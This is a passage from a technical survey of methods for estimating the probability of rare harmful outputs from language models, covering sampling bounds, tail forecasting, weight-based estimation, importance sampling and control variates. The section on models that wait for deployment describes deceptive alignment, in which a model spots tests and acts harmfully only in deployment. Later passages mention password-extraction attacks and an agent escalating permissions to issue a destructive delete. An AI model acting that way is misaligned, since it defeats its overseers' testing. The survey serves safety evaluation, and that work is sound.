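With δ = 0.05 and n = 100,000, the limit is 3 × 10⁻⁵, the same bound that counting gives when it finds no hits. The argument doesn't use the value 10⁻⁷, so the limit would be the same if every observed probability were 10⁻²⁰. When the observed probabilities vary from input to input, a formula can occasionally return a smaller bound without losing its stated confidence level. At 95% confidence, it can return less than half the limit in at most about 22% of samples.

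Showing that μ is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million inputs with either estimator, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes about 3 billion.

Exact probabilities give a higher lower bound on μ than counting with no hits, which can't rule out a μ of zero. If the evaluator computes a probability of 10⁻⁷ on all 100,000 sampled inputs, they can be 95% confident that at least 99.997% of the population has that value, so μ is at least about 10⁻⁷. However, these exact values can't rule out a much larger μ.

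To tighten the upper bound, the evaluator needs to know something about the inputs they did not draw. If they knew that π(x) never exceeds 0.001, missed inputs making up 3 × 10⁻⁵ of the distribution could add at most 3 × 10⁻⁸ to μ. But forward passes on the drawn inputs can't establish such a cap.

### Models that wait for deployment

A trigger population could arise by accident, perhaps because the model handles some rare file format badly. Researchers at ARC are more worried about a model that deliberately waits for the right input. Wu and Hilton call this possibility deceptive alignment, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is in training or deployment and behaves well only in training.

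Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that checks on every input whether the year is 2032 yet, and behaves normally until it is, then completely differently. An evaluator could try to write documents that seem to come from 2032, but a capable model might detect inconsistencies and infer that it is being tested. Hilton suggests randomising details the evaluator can't know, such as the name of the president, in the hope that some combination will look convincing. Wu and Hilton similarly propose an input distribution wide enough to give at least some probability to any input the model might receive in deployment.

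If the details are randomised, μ may be positive but could still be tiny. If a document convinces the model only when ten details are right, and each is right one time in ten, only one document in ten billion will convince it. The evaluator would need about 30 billion documents for a 95% chance of drawing one. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* makes the more general point that even billions of samples might not contain an input that leads to a catastrophe.

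The same article argues that a rough estimate could still be useful. A deceptive model would occasionally mistake a test for the real world and deliberately cause harm, whereas a harmless model would almost never cause a catastrophe by accident, because catastrophes are complicated. To tell the two apart, an evaluator would only need to distinguish a small probability from a far smaller one.

Exact probabilities might help reveal the risk from inputs that were not drawn if the model's behaviour changes gradually. Suppose a document dated 2032 only partly convinces the model, but raises the probability of the harmful output from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶. The evaluator would see this millionfold increase long before any sampled reply was harmful. If the model switches abruptly, however, every document that fails to convince it will look as safe as an ordinary one.

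### Extrapolating from the highest probabilities

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) rely on this kind of gradual change. They compute π(x) for a small set of queries and use the highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set.

They first convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln π(x)),

which is about −2.8 for a probability of 10⁻⁷, −1.9 for 10⁻³ and 0.4 for 0.5. With S(ψ) for the share of queries that score above ψ, they assume that the highest scores follow a straight line:

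ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores, then extends the line to S = 1/n to forecast the score that one query in n will exceed. Each time n grows tenfold, the logarithm of the forecast probability shrinks by the same factor. For example, if one query in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴, the exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² for one query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000.

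The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three families of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, whose upper tail gives the straight line. They justify this choice partly by analogy with the way a language model's prediction error falls steadily as developers use more computation to train it.

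They tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, using another model to write 100,000 queries for each. They had three proxies for a harmful reply:

- the exact probability of one specific sentence that contains the information
- the exact probability of a keyword in that sentence, given the query and the part of the sentence before it
- the share of sampled replies that contain the keyword anywhere.

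The keyword probability takes as little compute to calculate as the sentence probability and is usually higher, but it is realistic only if an attacker can write the start of the model's reply. Sampling whole replies comes closest to measuring what matters, but it takes far more compute.

In their main test, Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the top ten scores from 100 to 1,000 queries, then used it to forecast the highest probability of a specific sentence across 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude). A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 (2.4 orders of magnitude). The straight-line forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give developers false confidence.

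The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If this figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method is therefore often quite good but sometimes useless, and a developer has no obvious way to tell which forecasts are good. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

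Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of n queries produces the target when each gets a single sampled reply. This quantity is more closely related to μ than the highest probability in a set of queries is. Using 1,000 queries to forecast results for up to 500,000, they had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method. In a smaller experiment with sampled replies, the average error for the highest probability was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the events were much more common, showing up within a few hundred replies to a query.

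Angell and colleagues object that the sentence and keyword proxies are hand-crafted. They apply extreme value theory to their own estimates of each query's probability of getting a harmful reply, and report accurate predictions of average and worst-case harm on new queries. They also found that harmless-looking rewording can change that probability by several orders of magnitude, so a query missing from the sample can be far more or less likely to get a harmful reply than a near-copy in it.

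### When the highest probabilities mislead

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Their larger sets were at most 1,000 times the size of their test sets. The queries for each substance came from one model following one set of instructions, and real traffic is probably more varied.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two conditions for an accurate forecast. The tail must stay nearly straight all the way to the scale of deployment, and the test set must include the kinds of input that will score highest at that scale.

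The missed-trigger example fails the condition about the test set. Its ten highest scores are identical, so there is no trend to extend, and the natural forecast is 10⁻⁷ at any scale. If π(x) varied a little on ordinary inputs, the line would reflect that variation but contain no information about the trigger. Schwarzer and Niekum make the general point that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only common inputs can predict the rare scores.

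They also show that a line through the ten highest scores tends to give forecasts that are too high, even when the true tail is straight. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues underestimated only 34% of the time. Schwarzer and Niekum took real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with chatbots, and computed the probability that each reply would begin with an offensive word. On these prompts, however, the forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

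One solution is to change the model so that its worst behaviour is easier to forecast. In an experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised to extract it, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Fine-tuning the model to reduce the forecast error cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely.

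However, Schwarzer and Niekum's new test prompts used the same kinds of attack as their fine-tuning data, so their results don't show that the method would work for a trigger nobody has thought of.

### Estimating from the weights

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes an alternative called deductive estimation, which works out the probability from the model's weights without having to find an input that produces the target. Sampling, by contrast, relies on the checked inputs being representative of the rest. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that an evaluator checks. Sampling gives an estimated average of 1. If nothing found in the network explains the results, a deductive method with a default estimate of zero would count only those 100 inputs, giving an estimate of 100 divided by the number of possible inputs.

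An evaluator who understands part of the network can need far fewer samples. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million, and the evaluator can tell from the network's structure that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. The evaluator would have to sample about 10¹⁸ inputs to see one directly, but only about 3 million to roughly estimate the three separate probabilities.

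This calculation depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. A model that deliberately waits for 2032 might well have internal features that activate together, so a deductive method would have to detect that connection. Hilton imagines an algorithm that finds three neurons, each detecting a different detail of a document, and deduces that the model would misbehave if all three were active. The algorithm could do this without identifying a document that would activate them.

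ARC has so far shown a clear advantage over sampling only in much simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, basic neural networks that alternate between weighted sums and a fixed non-linear function. (The earlier study with Hilton was by Gabriel Wu.) The weights were random, and the inputs were drawn independently from a normal distribution.

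Their method follows the whole distribution of inputs through the network, one layer at a time, without running the network on any individual input. It describes the distribution at each layer by its cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with the means and covariances. The later cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution. The method updates the cumulants exactly after each weighted sum and approximately after each non-linear function.

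To test the method on rare events, Wu and colleagues changed the last non-linear function to return 1 if its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output over inputs is then a failure probability of the kind engineers estimate. The networks had four hidden layers of 256 units, and the method used about as much computation as running 5,695 samples.

For probabilities 100 times below 1/N, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, the method's relative error was under 30%. Counting with 5,695 samples would have a relative error of about 1,000%, which is worse than the 100% error from always guessing zero. The method beat every alternative Wu and colleagues tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times below 1/N. For still rarer events, no method they tried did much better than guessing zero.

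One alternative was to sample the value just before the threshold and fit a normal distribution to the samples, much as Gaussian Logit Difference does. Adding the third cumulant, which measures skewness, improved the estimates. Calculating that cumulant from the weights worked better than estimating it from samples.

In a wide network with random weights, each unit adds up many small contributions, so its distribution is close to normal and a few statistics describe its tail fairly well. The missed-trigger example is in some ways the opposite, because a branch that activates on one input in a million would hardly change a mean or a covariance. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that specific higher-order departures from normality can matter much more in trained networks. The algorithm would have to track these departures, perhaps with guidance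 that it builds up during training, and the researchers have not yet developed a way to do this.

For networks with eight hidden layers, the method's most detailed version was less accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation. The method also needs a mathematical description of the input distribution, which a collection of real prompts doesn't provide.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) conjectures that a deductive method can match sampling on any network, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure. It has also started a competition to improve its algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes. Entrants will work on the same kind of random network, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

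## Importance sampling over inputs

When the inputs that matter are too rare to appear in an ordinary sample, an evaluator can draw inputs from another distribution, in which they are more common, and then correct for the change. Several of the methods described earlier do this with replies to a single input. Here the evaluator draws the inputs themselves from a proposal, q(x), and multiplies each result by a weight, p(x)/q(x), which is small for inputs that the proposal favours:

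μ̂ = (1/n) Σ π(x_i) · p(x_i)/q(x_i).

The estimate is unbiased if q(x) is positive for every input that can both occur and produce the target.

In the uneven population, for example, the target is possible only on a topic that makes up 1% of inputs. Suppose the evaluator draws half the inputs from that topic. Each input on the topic then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and contributes 0.02 × 10⁻⁴ = 2 × 10⁻⁶. The other half contribute zero, so the average is still 10⁻⁶. With 100,000 inputs, the relative standard error falls from 3.1% to 0.3%.

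The evaluator needs the ratio p(x)/q(x) for every sampled input. This is easy to compute for a template, or for tokens drawn independently. A collection of real prompts has no formula for p(x), but the evaluator can still oversample or undersample categories of prompts if they know each category's share.

### The best proposal

With exact probabilities, each draw contributes π(x)p(x)/q(x). This is the same number for every input if q is proportional to p(x)π(x), so the best proposal is

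q*(x) = p(x)π(x)/μ.

Every draw then contributes exactly μ, and the variance is zero.

For a deterministic system, π(x) is 1 on inputs that fail and 0 elsewhere, so q* is the original distribution restricted to failing inputs, and the variance is again zero. According to Cao and Choe, this result dates from the 1950s.

The best proposal is different if the evaluator sees only one sampled output Y per input. Chen and Choe derived it for simulators with hidden randomness. Each draw contributes Y·p(x)/q(x), and since Y² = Y, the mean of the squared contribution is Σ π(x)p(x)²/q(x). The proposal's probabilities sum to one, so multiplying by Σ q(x) changes nothing, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

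Σ [√π(x) · p(x)/√q(x)]² · Σ [√q(x)]² ≥ [Σ p(x)√π(x)]² = (E√π)².

The two sides are equal when q is proportional to p(x)√π(x), so this is the best proposal. Subtracting μ² shows that the variance per draw is at least (E√π)² − μ².

The table applies these results to the three populations. It gives the relative standard error with 100,000 inputs.

| Population | Counting, ordinary inputs | Averaging, ordinary inputs | One sampled output, best proposal | Exact π(x), best proposal |
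|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 316% | 0 | 316% | 0 |
| Uneven | 316% | 3.1% | 32% | 0 |
| Trigger | 316% | 316% | 0 | 0 |

In the even population, all inputs are equally likely to produce the target, so favoring some over others doesn't help. In the uneven population, the best proposal draws only inputs on the relevant topic. Each sampled output still has a one in 10,000 chance of being the target, so the evaluator can expect ten hits. In the trigger population, the best proposal draws only triggers, and every output is the target.

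Exact probabilities make the clearest difference in importance sampling, because they allow the best proposal to reduce the variance to zero in every population, while sampled outputs remain random whichever inputs are chosen. Even with the best proposal, sampled outputs can give a larger error than exact probabilities averaged over ordinary inputs. In the earlier log-normal example, where ln π(x) has a variance of 4.5 and μ is one in a million, the best proposal reduces the error with sampled outputs from 316% to about 180%, while averaging exact probabilities over ordinary inputs gives an error of 3.0%.

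The proposal p(x)π(x)/μ, which is perfect with exact probabilities, can be useless with sampled outputs. The mean squared contribution is then μ times the share of inputs that can produce the target. Under plain temperature sampling that share is 100%, so the variance is the same as for counting on ordinary inputs. Hits are more frequent, but each has a weight of μ/π(x), so an occasional hit on an input with a small π(x) can outweigh all the others.

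Sampling K outputs per input moves the best proposal from one form to the other. It is proportional to

p(x) · √(π(x)² + π(x)(1 − π(x))/K),

which is close to p(x)√π(x) when K is much smaller than 1/π(x) and close to p(x)π(x) when K is much larger. Cao and Choe also let the number of runs differ between inputs. The best allocation gives the fewest repeats to the inputs most likely to fail, since their outcomes are the least uncertain relative to their size.

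### The unknown constant

An evaluator cannot use the zero-variance proposal directly, because its formula contains μ. If the evaluator could compute q*(x) for a single input on which the target is possible, it could divide p(x)π(x) by q*(x) and obtain μ without sampling.

Engineers therefore approximate the best proposal. Chen and Choe use some of their runs as a pilot sample, estimate from it how the failure probability depends on the input, and draw the remaining inputs from the resulting proposal. For a wind turbine, this needed 49% to 95% fewer runs than counting. But the input was a single number, the average wind speed, and the failure probability was about 1%. Chen and Choe advise against their more flexible version for inputs with more than about four variables, and a prompt has far more than that.

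With exact probabilities, the evaluator knows q* up to the constant, which is enough to draw inputs from it. The simplest way is to draw x from p and keep it with probability π(x), as in the BUS method for updating failure probabilities. The kept inputs follow q* exactly, but they are only a share μ of the draws, so getting one takes about a million draws.

A Markov chain can be much faster. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm proposes a small change to the current input and accepts it with a probability that depends on the ratio of p(x)π(x) after the change to its value before, corrected for how likely each change was to be proposed. The constant μ cancels from this ratio. If the chain runs for long enough, it visits inputs in proportion to how often they would cause the target in deployment. These inputs would help a developer fix the problem.

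However, we cannot tell from the visited inputs how common the problem is. If π(x) were a thousand times smaller on every input, q* would be unchanged and the chain would visit the same inputs just as often. Bayesian statisticians face the same difficulty. With p as the prior distribution and π as the likelihood, q* is the posterior distribution and μ is the marginal likelihood. Statisticians can use a Markov chain to sample from a posterior without knowing the marginal likelihood, but calculating it is a separate and often harder problem.

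### Two methods for searching over inputs

Wu and Hilton developed two importance sampling methods for greedy decoding, and each handles the constant differently.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses a proposal simple enough for its constant to be known. It keeps the token positions independent but changes the distribution at each one:

q_i(v) ∝ p_i(v) · exp(s_i(v)/T).

Here p_i(v) is the original probability of token v at position i, and T is a temperature for the search, unrelated to the decoding temperature. The score s_i(v) estimates how much token v at that position would raise the target's logit. ITGIS learns the scores as it goes:

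1. Set every score to zero, so that the proposal equals the original distribution.
2. Draw 256 inputs from the current proposal and compute the gradient of the target's logit with respect to each input token.
3. Average these gradients and combine them with those from previous batches, counting each older batch 0.9 times as much as the next.
4. On the same 256 inputs, compute the average of p(x)/q(x) times the failure indicator, which is 1 if the target ranks first.
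5. Rebuild the proposal from the new scores and repeat, for 256 batches in total. The final estimate is the mean over batches.

Normalising the proposal only requires a sum over the vocabulary at each position, so q(x) can be computed exactly. But because the proposal samples each position independently, it can't represent interactions between tokens. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model whose target logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same. The proposal can favour particular tokens at both positions, but not matching pairs in general.

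Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can capture such interactions because it scores the whole input. With z_t(x) for the target's logit,

q(x) = p(x) · exp(z_t(x)/T)/Z, where Z = E_p[exp(z_t(x)/T)].

The method draws inputs with a Markov chain:

1. Start from an input drawn from the original distribution.
2. Pick a position at random and use the gradient there to propose a replacement token that is likely to raise the target's logit.
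3. Accept or reject the replacement with the Metropolis–Hastings rule, in which Z cancels.
4. Run 32 chains like this side by side, discard the first 1,024 steps of each and keep the next 2,048, which gives 65,536 inputs.

The weights still require Z. Wu and Hilton avoid spending extra samples on it by using the identity

E_p[exp(z_t(x)/T)] = 1/E_q[exp(−z_t(x)/T)],

whose right-hand side they can estimate from the inputs they already have. (The last line of their pseudocode has the weight upside down, but the formula in the text is correct.)

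Substituting this estimate of Z into the final average gives

μ̂ = Σ exp(−z_t(x_i)/T) · 1[target ranks first on x_i] / Σ exp(−z_t(x_i)/T).

MHIS estimates the probability as a weighted fraction of the visited inputs that produce the target. Suppose T = 1 and the chains visit 900 inputs where the target has the highest logit, at 15, and 100 where it has a logit of 5 and another token's is higher. The estimate is about 0.0004, although 90% of the visited inputs produce the target. If the chains had missed the other 100 inputs, the estimate would have been 1. The chains therefore need to visit both inputs that produce the target and inputs that don't, and T controls the balance. Wu and Hilton chose T by testing nine values on targets with known probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which are more common than the targets in the main experiment. They report that the way they estimate Z matters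 little in practice, because most of the error comes from other steps.

Adapting either method to a model that samples its output takes a change to one line, the final average:

greedy: (1/n) Σ [p(x_i)/q(x_i)] · 1[target ranks first on x_i]

sampled: (1/n) Σ [p(x_i)/q(x_i)] · π(x_i)

Under plain temperature sampling, the second line can't return zero, whereas Parulekar and Liu found that both methods often returned zero for the rarest greedy targets. A positive estimate can still be far too low. Guiding the search by ln π(x) instead of the target's logit would probably also help, since a change to the input can raise that logit while raising a competitor's even more.

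### Reaching the target in stages

Using ln π(x) as the score with T = 1 would make the MHIS proposal equal to q*. The difficulty would then lie entirely in estimating the normalizing constant, μ. The estimate would be n/Σ(1/π(x_i)), the harmonic mean of the visited probabilities. In the uneven population, the chain would never visit the 99% of inputs on which the target is impossible, so every visited input would have π(x) = 10⁻⁴. The estimate would therefore be 10⁻⁴, a hundred times too high. Even if the target had a probability of 10⁻¹² instead of zero on that 99% of inputs, the chain would visit them only about once in a million steps.

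A more reliable approach uses a series of distributions between p and q*, each proportional to p(x)π(x)^b for some power b between 0 and 1. At b = 0 the constant is 1, and at b = 1 it is μ. With three equal steps,

μ = E₀[π^(1/3)] · E₁[π^(1/3)] · E₂[π^(1/3)],

where the three averages are over inputs drawn with b = 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Neighbouring distributions overlap much more than p and q* do, so each average is easier to estimate than μ itself.

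Suppose μ is one in a billion and ln π(x) is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. To reach a relative standard error of 10%, counting needs 100 billion inputs, averaging exact probabilities over ordinary inputs needs about 810,000, and sampling in three stages needs about 1,550 independent draws in total. In practice, the later draws would come from a Markov chain, where each input resembles the one before, so the evaluator would need more than 1,550 steps.

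An engineer can't use powers in this way, because the failure indicator is either 0 or 1 and raising it to a positive power changes nothing. In *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, Gao and Karniadakis (2025) create the intermediate stages by replacing the indicator with the smooth function Φ(−g/σ), where g is the limit-state function. They gradually reduce σ, choosing each reduction so that the weights vary by a set amount. At each stage they fit a distribution with a known normalizing constant, and they use the final one as the proposal. A language model's exact output probability is already a graded function of the input.

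Another approach builds each input one token at a time. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) estimate the average score that a function gives to text generated by a language model. This average is the normalising constant of the distribution that favours high-scoring text. They apply the method to replies, but the same mathematics would give an estimate of μ if a language model wrote the prompts and π(x) were the score. Wu and Hilton suggest input distributions of this kind for future work, and describe twisted sequential Monte Carlo as a more advanced version of their importance sampling methods.

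The method extends many partial texts in parallel. A twist function forecasts the final score of each one, and after every new token the method copies texts whose forecast has risen and drops those whose forecast has fallen. The average weight at each step estimates the ratio between two successive constants, and the product of these ratios is an unbiased estimate of the final constant. Poor forecasts increase the variance without introducing bias. With a perfect forecast, the estimate would have no variance, but the forecast's value before the first token would already be μ.

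Later methods mainly change how the search is guided, and they also deal mostly with replies. Liu and colleagues judge partial replies using the model's internal representations, so they don't need to train a proposal. Yang and colleagues do train one, and they point out that learning twist functions for a yes-or-no event requires examples of the event, which can be a rare-event problem in itself. If π(x) is the score, every finished prompt provides some information.

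### When the search has nothing to follow

Exact probabilities can guide a search over prompts long before the target output appears in a sample. If changing one word raises π(x) from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁰, two forward passes are enough to measure the hundredfold increase, whereas comparing the two prompts by sampling replies would take trillions of attempts. For a greedy model, the margin between logits can provide similar guidance, as g does for an engineer.

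Graded scores also seem to help when training proposals. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) trained a model to generate bad replies so that they could make another model less likely to produce them. In limited tests, giving worse replies more weight worked better than favouring every reply that scored below a fixed threshold. They suspect this is because the threshold gives no signal when none of the sampled replies fall below it.

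The function that guides the search doesn't have to match the event exactly. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A search could use the probability of the delete command alone, while the estimate counts only cases that meet both conditions. This wastes some samples on cases where the agent lacks permission. A function that misses some of the ways the event can happen is a bigger problem, because the proposal may then sample those cases even less often than the original input distribution does.

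Importance sampling needs to find inputs that produce the rare output, so it can fail when nearby inputs don't help locate them. In Wu and Hilton's example, a model computes a cryptographic hash (SHA-256), and an input whose hash is almost right is no closer to an input with the right hash than any other. The probability is still easy to estimate if one treats the hash as random. The chance that it begins with nine particular hexadecimal digits is then 16⁻⁹, or about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

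An isolated trigger causes the same difficulty. In the earlier example of the missed trigger, the ideal proposal would draw trigger inputs ten times out of eleven. But if a chain changed one token at a time, π(x) would be 10⁻⁷ before and after almost every change, and the chain might never reach the trigger. Yang and colleagues give a similar reason why the rewriting procedure they tested on replies failed: small edits rarely reach an isolated group of texts.

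Knowledge from outside the search can help. Suppose the evaluator suspects a rare file format that appears in one input in 10,000, and one in 100 of those inputs is a trigger. If they draw half of 100,000 inputs from the ordinary distribution and half from inputs with that format, they can expect about 500 triggers and a relative standard error of about 4%. The ordinary half also keeps every weight at or below 2, so if the suspicion is wrong, the evaluator loses little more than the other half of the sample.

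### Warning signs

The most common sign of a poor proposal is that a few weighted results dominate the total. A standard measure is the effective sample size,

(Σ w_i)²/Σ w_i²,

where w_i is the contribution of draw i, here π(x_i)p(x_i)/q(x_i). If 999 draws contribute 1 each and one contributes 1,000, the effective sample size is about 4. A single input then supplies about half of the estimate.

Estimates that jump between runs are another sign that the search has missed some triggers. Suppose μ is one in a million, two kinds of trigger each account for half of it, and the search has found only one kind. The evaluator draws half of 100,000 inputs from the kind it found and half from the ordinary distribution. About 97.5% of runs contain no trigger of the second kind and give an estimate very close to 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the true value. Nearly all the rest contain one and give about 2 × 10⁻⁵, 20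 times the true value. Ten runs would all give the low estimate about 78% of the time, so agreement between a few runs is weak evidence that the search found every kind of trigger.

Yang and colleagues use the effective sample size to adjust their proposal during training, but warn that it can stay high while the proposal gives too little probability to important cases that have not appeared in the samples. If the search never reached the isolated trigger, the weighted results could all be the same and the runs could all agree, even though the estimate would be eleven times too low.

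Zhao and colleagues' work on twisted sequential Monte Carlo provides a stronger check. The average logarithm of unbiased estimates of the constant is, in expectation, a lower bound on the constant's logarithm. Given one exact draw from the ideal distribution, the method can also produce an upper bound, and a wide gap between the two bounds reveals a poor proposal. For μ, an input on which ordinary counting has produced the target is an exact draw, because such inputs follow q*. Finding one such input for a one-in-a-million target takes about a million sampled outputs.

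## Control variates

Importance sampling changes which inputs the evaluator draws. The method of control variates keeps the ordinary inputs and corrects the estimate afterwards. It needs a second quantity, h(x), that the evaluator can compute on every input and whose average over the input distribution they already know. If h is higher than expected in the sample, and inputs with a high h tend to have a high π(x), the estimate of μ is probably too high as well. The evaluator therefore lowers it:

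μ̂ = (1/n) Σ [π(x_i) − β(h(x_i) − E[h])].

The coefficient β sets the size of the correction. Since h(x) − E[h] averages to zero, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed β.

In the uneven population, for example, let h(x) be 1 on the topic where the target is possible and 0 elsewhere. The topic makes up 1% of inputs, so E[h] = 0.01. If 1,031 of 100,000 sampled inputs are on the topic, averaging π(x) gives 1.031 × 10⁻⁶. With β = 10⁻⁴, the correction is 10⁻⁴ × (0.01031 − 0.01) = 3.1 × 10⁻⁸, and subtracting it gives exactly 10⁻⁶.

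### Choosing the coefficient

The variance per input is

Var(π) − 2β Cov(π, h) + β² Var(h).

The variance of π(x) − βh(x) is lowest at β* = Cov(π, h)/Var(h). Its value there is (1 − ρ²)Var(π), where ρ is the correlation between π(x) and h(x). A correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of the variance, and a correlation of 0.9 removes 81%. Pham and Gorodetsky show that any β between 0 and 2β* gives some reduction, so a rough value is often good enough.

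The evaluator usually has to estimate β from the sample, which adds some variance. Pham and Gorodetsky analyse a version that splits the sample into K batches. With one control, estimating β multiplies the remaining variance by 1 + 1/(K − 3), or about 1.11 for 12 batches. The control reduces variance overall only if K exceeds 2 + 1/ρ². Four batches are enough if ρ² is 0.6, but it takes more than 20,000 if ρ² is 5 × 10⁻⁵. These results require batch averages to be roughly normal, and they are far from normal when most batches contain no failures.

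### Why most controls don't help counting

The same correction works for counting, with the failure indicator Y_i in place of π(x_i). But if h depends only on the input, it usually achieves very little. On a given input, h(x) is a constant and Y has mean π(x), so E[Yh] = E[πh]. Since Y and π also have the same mean, Cov(Y, h) = Cov(π, h). Therefore

ρ²(Y, h) = Cov(π, h)² / [μ(1 − μ) Var(h)] = ρ²(π, h) · Var(π)/[μ(1 − μ)].

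The last factor is the share of the counting variance that comes from differences between inputs. For a rare target, this share is roughly the chance that a failure recurs when the evaluator reruns the same input. If failures recur one time in ten, even a perfect control variate based on the input removes only about 10% of the variance.

In the uneven population, the topic control removes all of the averaging estimator's variance but only about 0.01% of the counting estimator's. In the even population, no input-based control helps. In the trigger population, the factor is 1, so a control could in principle remove all the variance, but h would have to identify the triggers.

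A control that also depends on the output can reduce the variance further. One example is Y − π(x), which has mean zero on every input. Its best coefficient is 1, and subtracting it from Y gives π(x), so the averaging estimator is itself a control variate estimator.

Re and colleagues generalise this to quantities that depend on a whole reply. Their control is the difference between the usual estimate and one that uses exact next-token probabilities, and they fit its coefficient instead of setting it to 1. This helped with the KL divergence. On the few prompts where using exact probabilities had increased the variance, fitting the coefficient reduced the median variance from 13% above that of the usual estimator to 3% below it.

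Another possible control variate is an automated judge's rating of the reply. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) uses automated ratings as a control for human ratings, which reduces the number of human ratings needed by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two. This could reduce the human rating needed to check replies for a behaviour class, but it still requires sampling enough replies for the rare behaviour to appear.

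### A control with an exactly known mean

For most functions of a prompt, E[h] is as hard to calculate as μ. It is easy if the input tokens are independent, as in Wu and Hilton's benchmark. Give each token v at position i a score s_i(v), and let

h(x) = exp(a + Σ_i s_i(x_i)).

The exponential of a sum is a product, and the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means:

E[h] = e^a · Π_i Σ_v p_i(v) exp(s_i(v)).

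For example, a two-token input might start with "He" or "She", each with probability 1/2, and end with a full stop (probability 0.9) or an exclamation mark (0.1). If "She" triples h, an exclamation mark multiplies it by 11, and the other two tokens leave it unchanged, the mean factors at the two positions are (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and 0.9 + 0.1 × 11 = 2. With e^a = 10⁻⁷, E[h] is 10⁻⁷ × 2 × 2 = 4 × 10⁻⁷. For 20 positions and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, the formula requires fewer than a million exponentials and no forward passes.

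The scores could come from gradients, as in ITGIS, or from a regression of ln π(x) on the tokens in a pilot sample. The formula for the mean is exact no matter how poor the scores are, as long as the evaluator fixes them before drawing the main sample. But like ITGIS, additive scores miss interactions between tokens, so they probably work less well for larger models.

Some control variates computed from outputs also have exactly known means. If model p gives nonzero probability to every text that model q does, the ratio q(y)/p(y) averages exactly 1 over texts y sampled from p. This makes the ratio a convenient control variate for estimating the KL divergence between p and q. Amini and colleagues report that many libraries for training language models use control variates for this purpose.

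### The same score as a control or a proposal

The function h can also define a proposal distribution q(x) proportional to p(x)h(x). As in ITGIS, the evaluator can draw each token independently. The normalising constant is E[h], which must already be computed to use h as a control variate.

In an example that compares the two uses, μ = 10⁻⁶ and ln π(x) is normally distributed with a variance of 4.5. The score explains 4 of that variance, and the remaining 0.5 is independent of the score. The relative variance of π(x), meaning its variance divided by μ², is e^4.5 − 1 ≈ 89.

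- As a control, h has ρ² = (e⁴ − 1)/(e^4.5 − 1) ≈ 0.60, so the relative variance falls about 2.5 times, to 35.
- As a proposal, h leaves only the unexplained part of ln π(x), so the relative variance falls to e^0.5 − 1 ≈ 0.65.

Sampling an output instead of computing π(x) gives a relative variance of about a million before any variance reduction. The control then has a ρ² of only 5 × 10⁻⁵, so it makes practically no difference. A proposal still helps somewhat if it uses √h, the better choice for sampled outputs. The table gives the relative standard errors with 100,000 inputs.

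| Use of the score | Exact π(x) | One sampled output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 316% |
| Control | 1.9% | 316% |
| Proposal | 0.3% | 192% |

The score explains 89% of the variance in ln π(x) but only 60% of the variance in π(x). Most of the variance in π(x) comes from a few inputs with high scores, where a modest error in ln π(x) is a large absolute error in π(x). A proposal draws these inputs often and gives them small weights, but a control leaves them as rare in the sample as before. In this example, the control leaves e⁴ ≈ 55 times as much variance as the proposal, and this ratio is the same whatever the size of the unexplained part of ln π(x).

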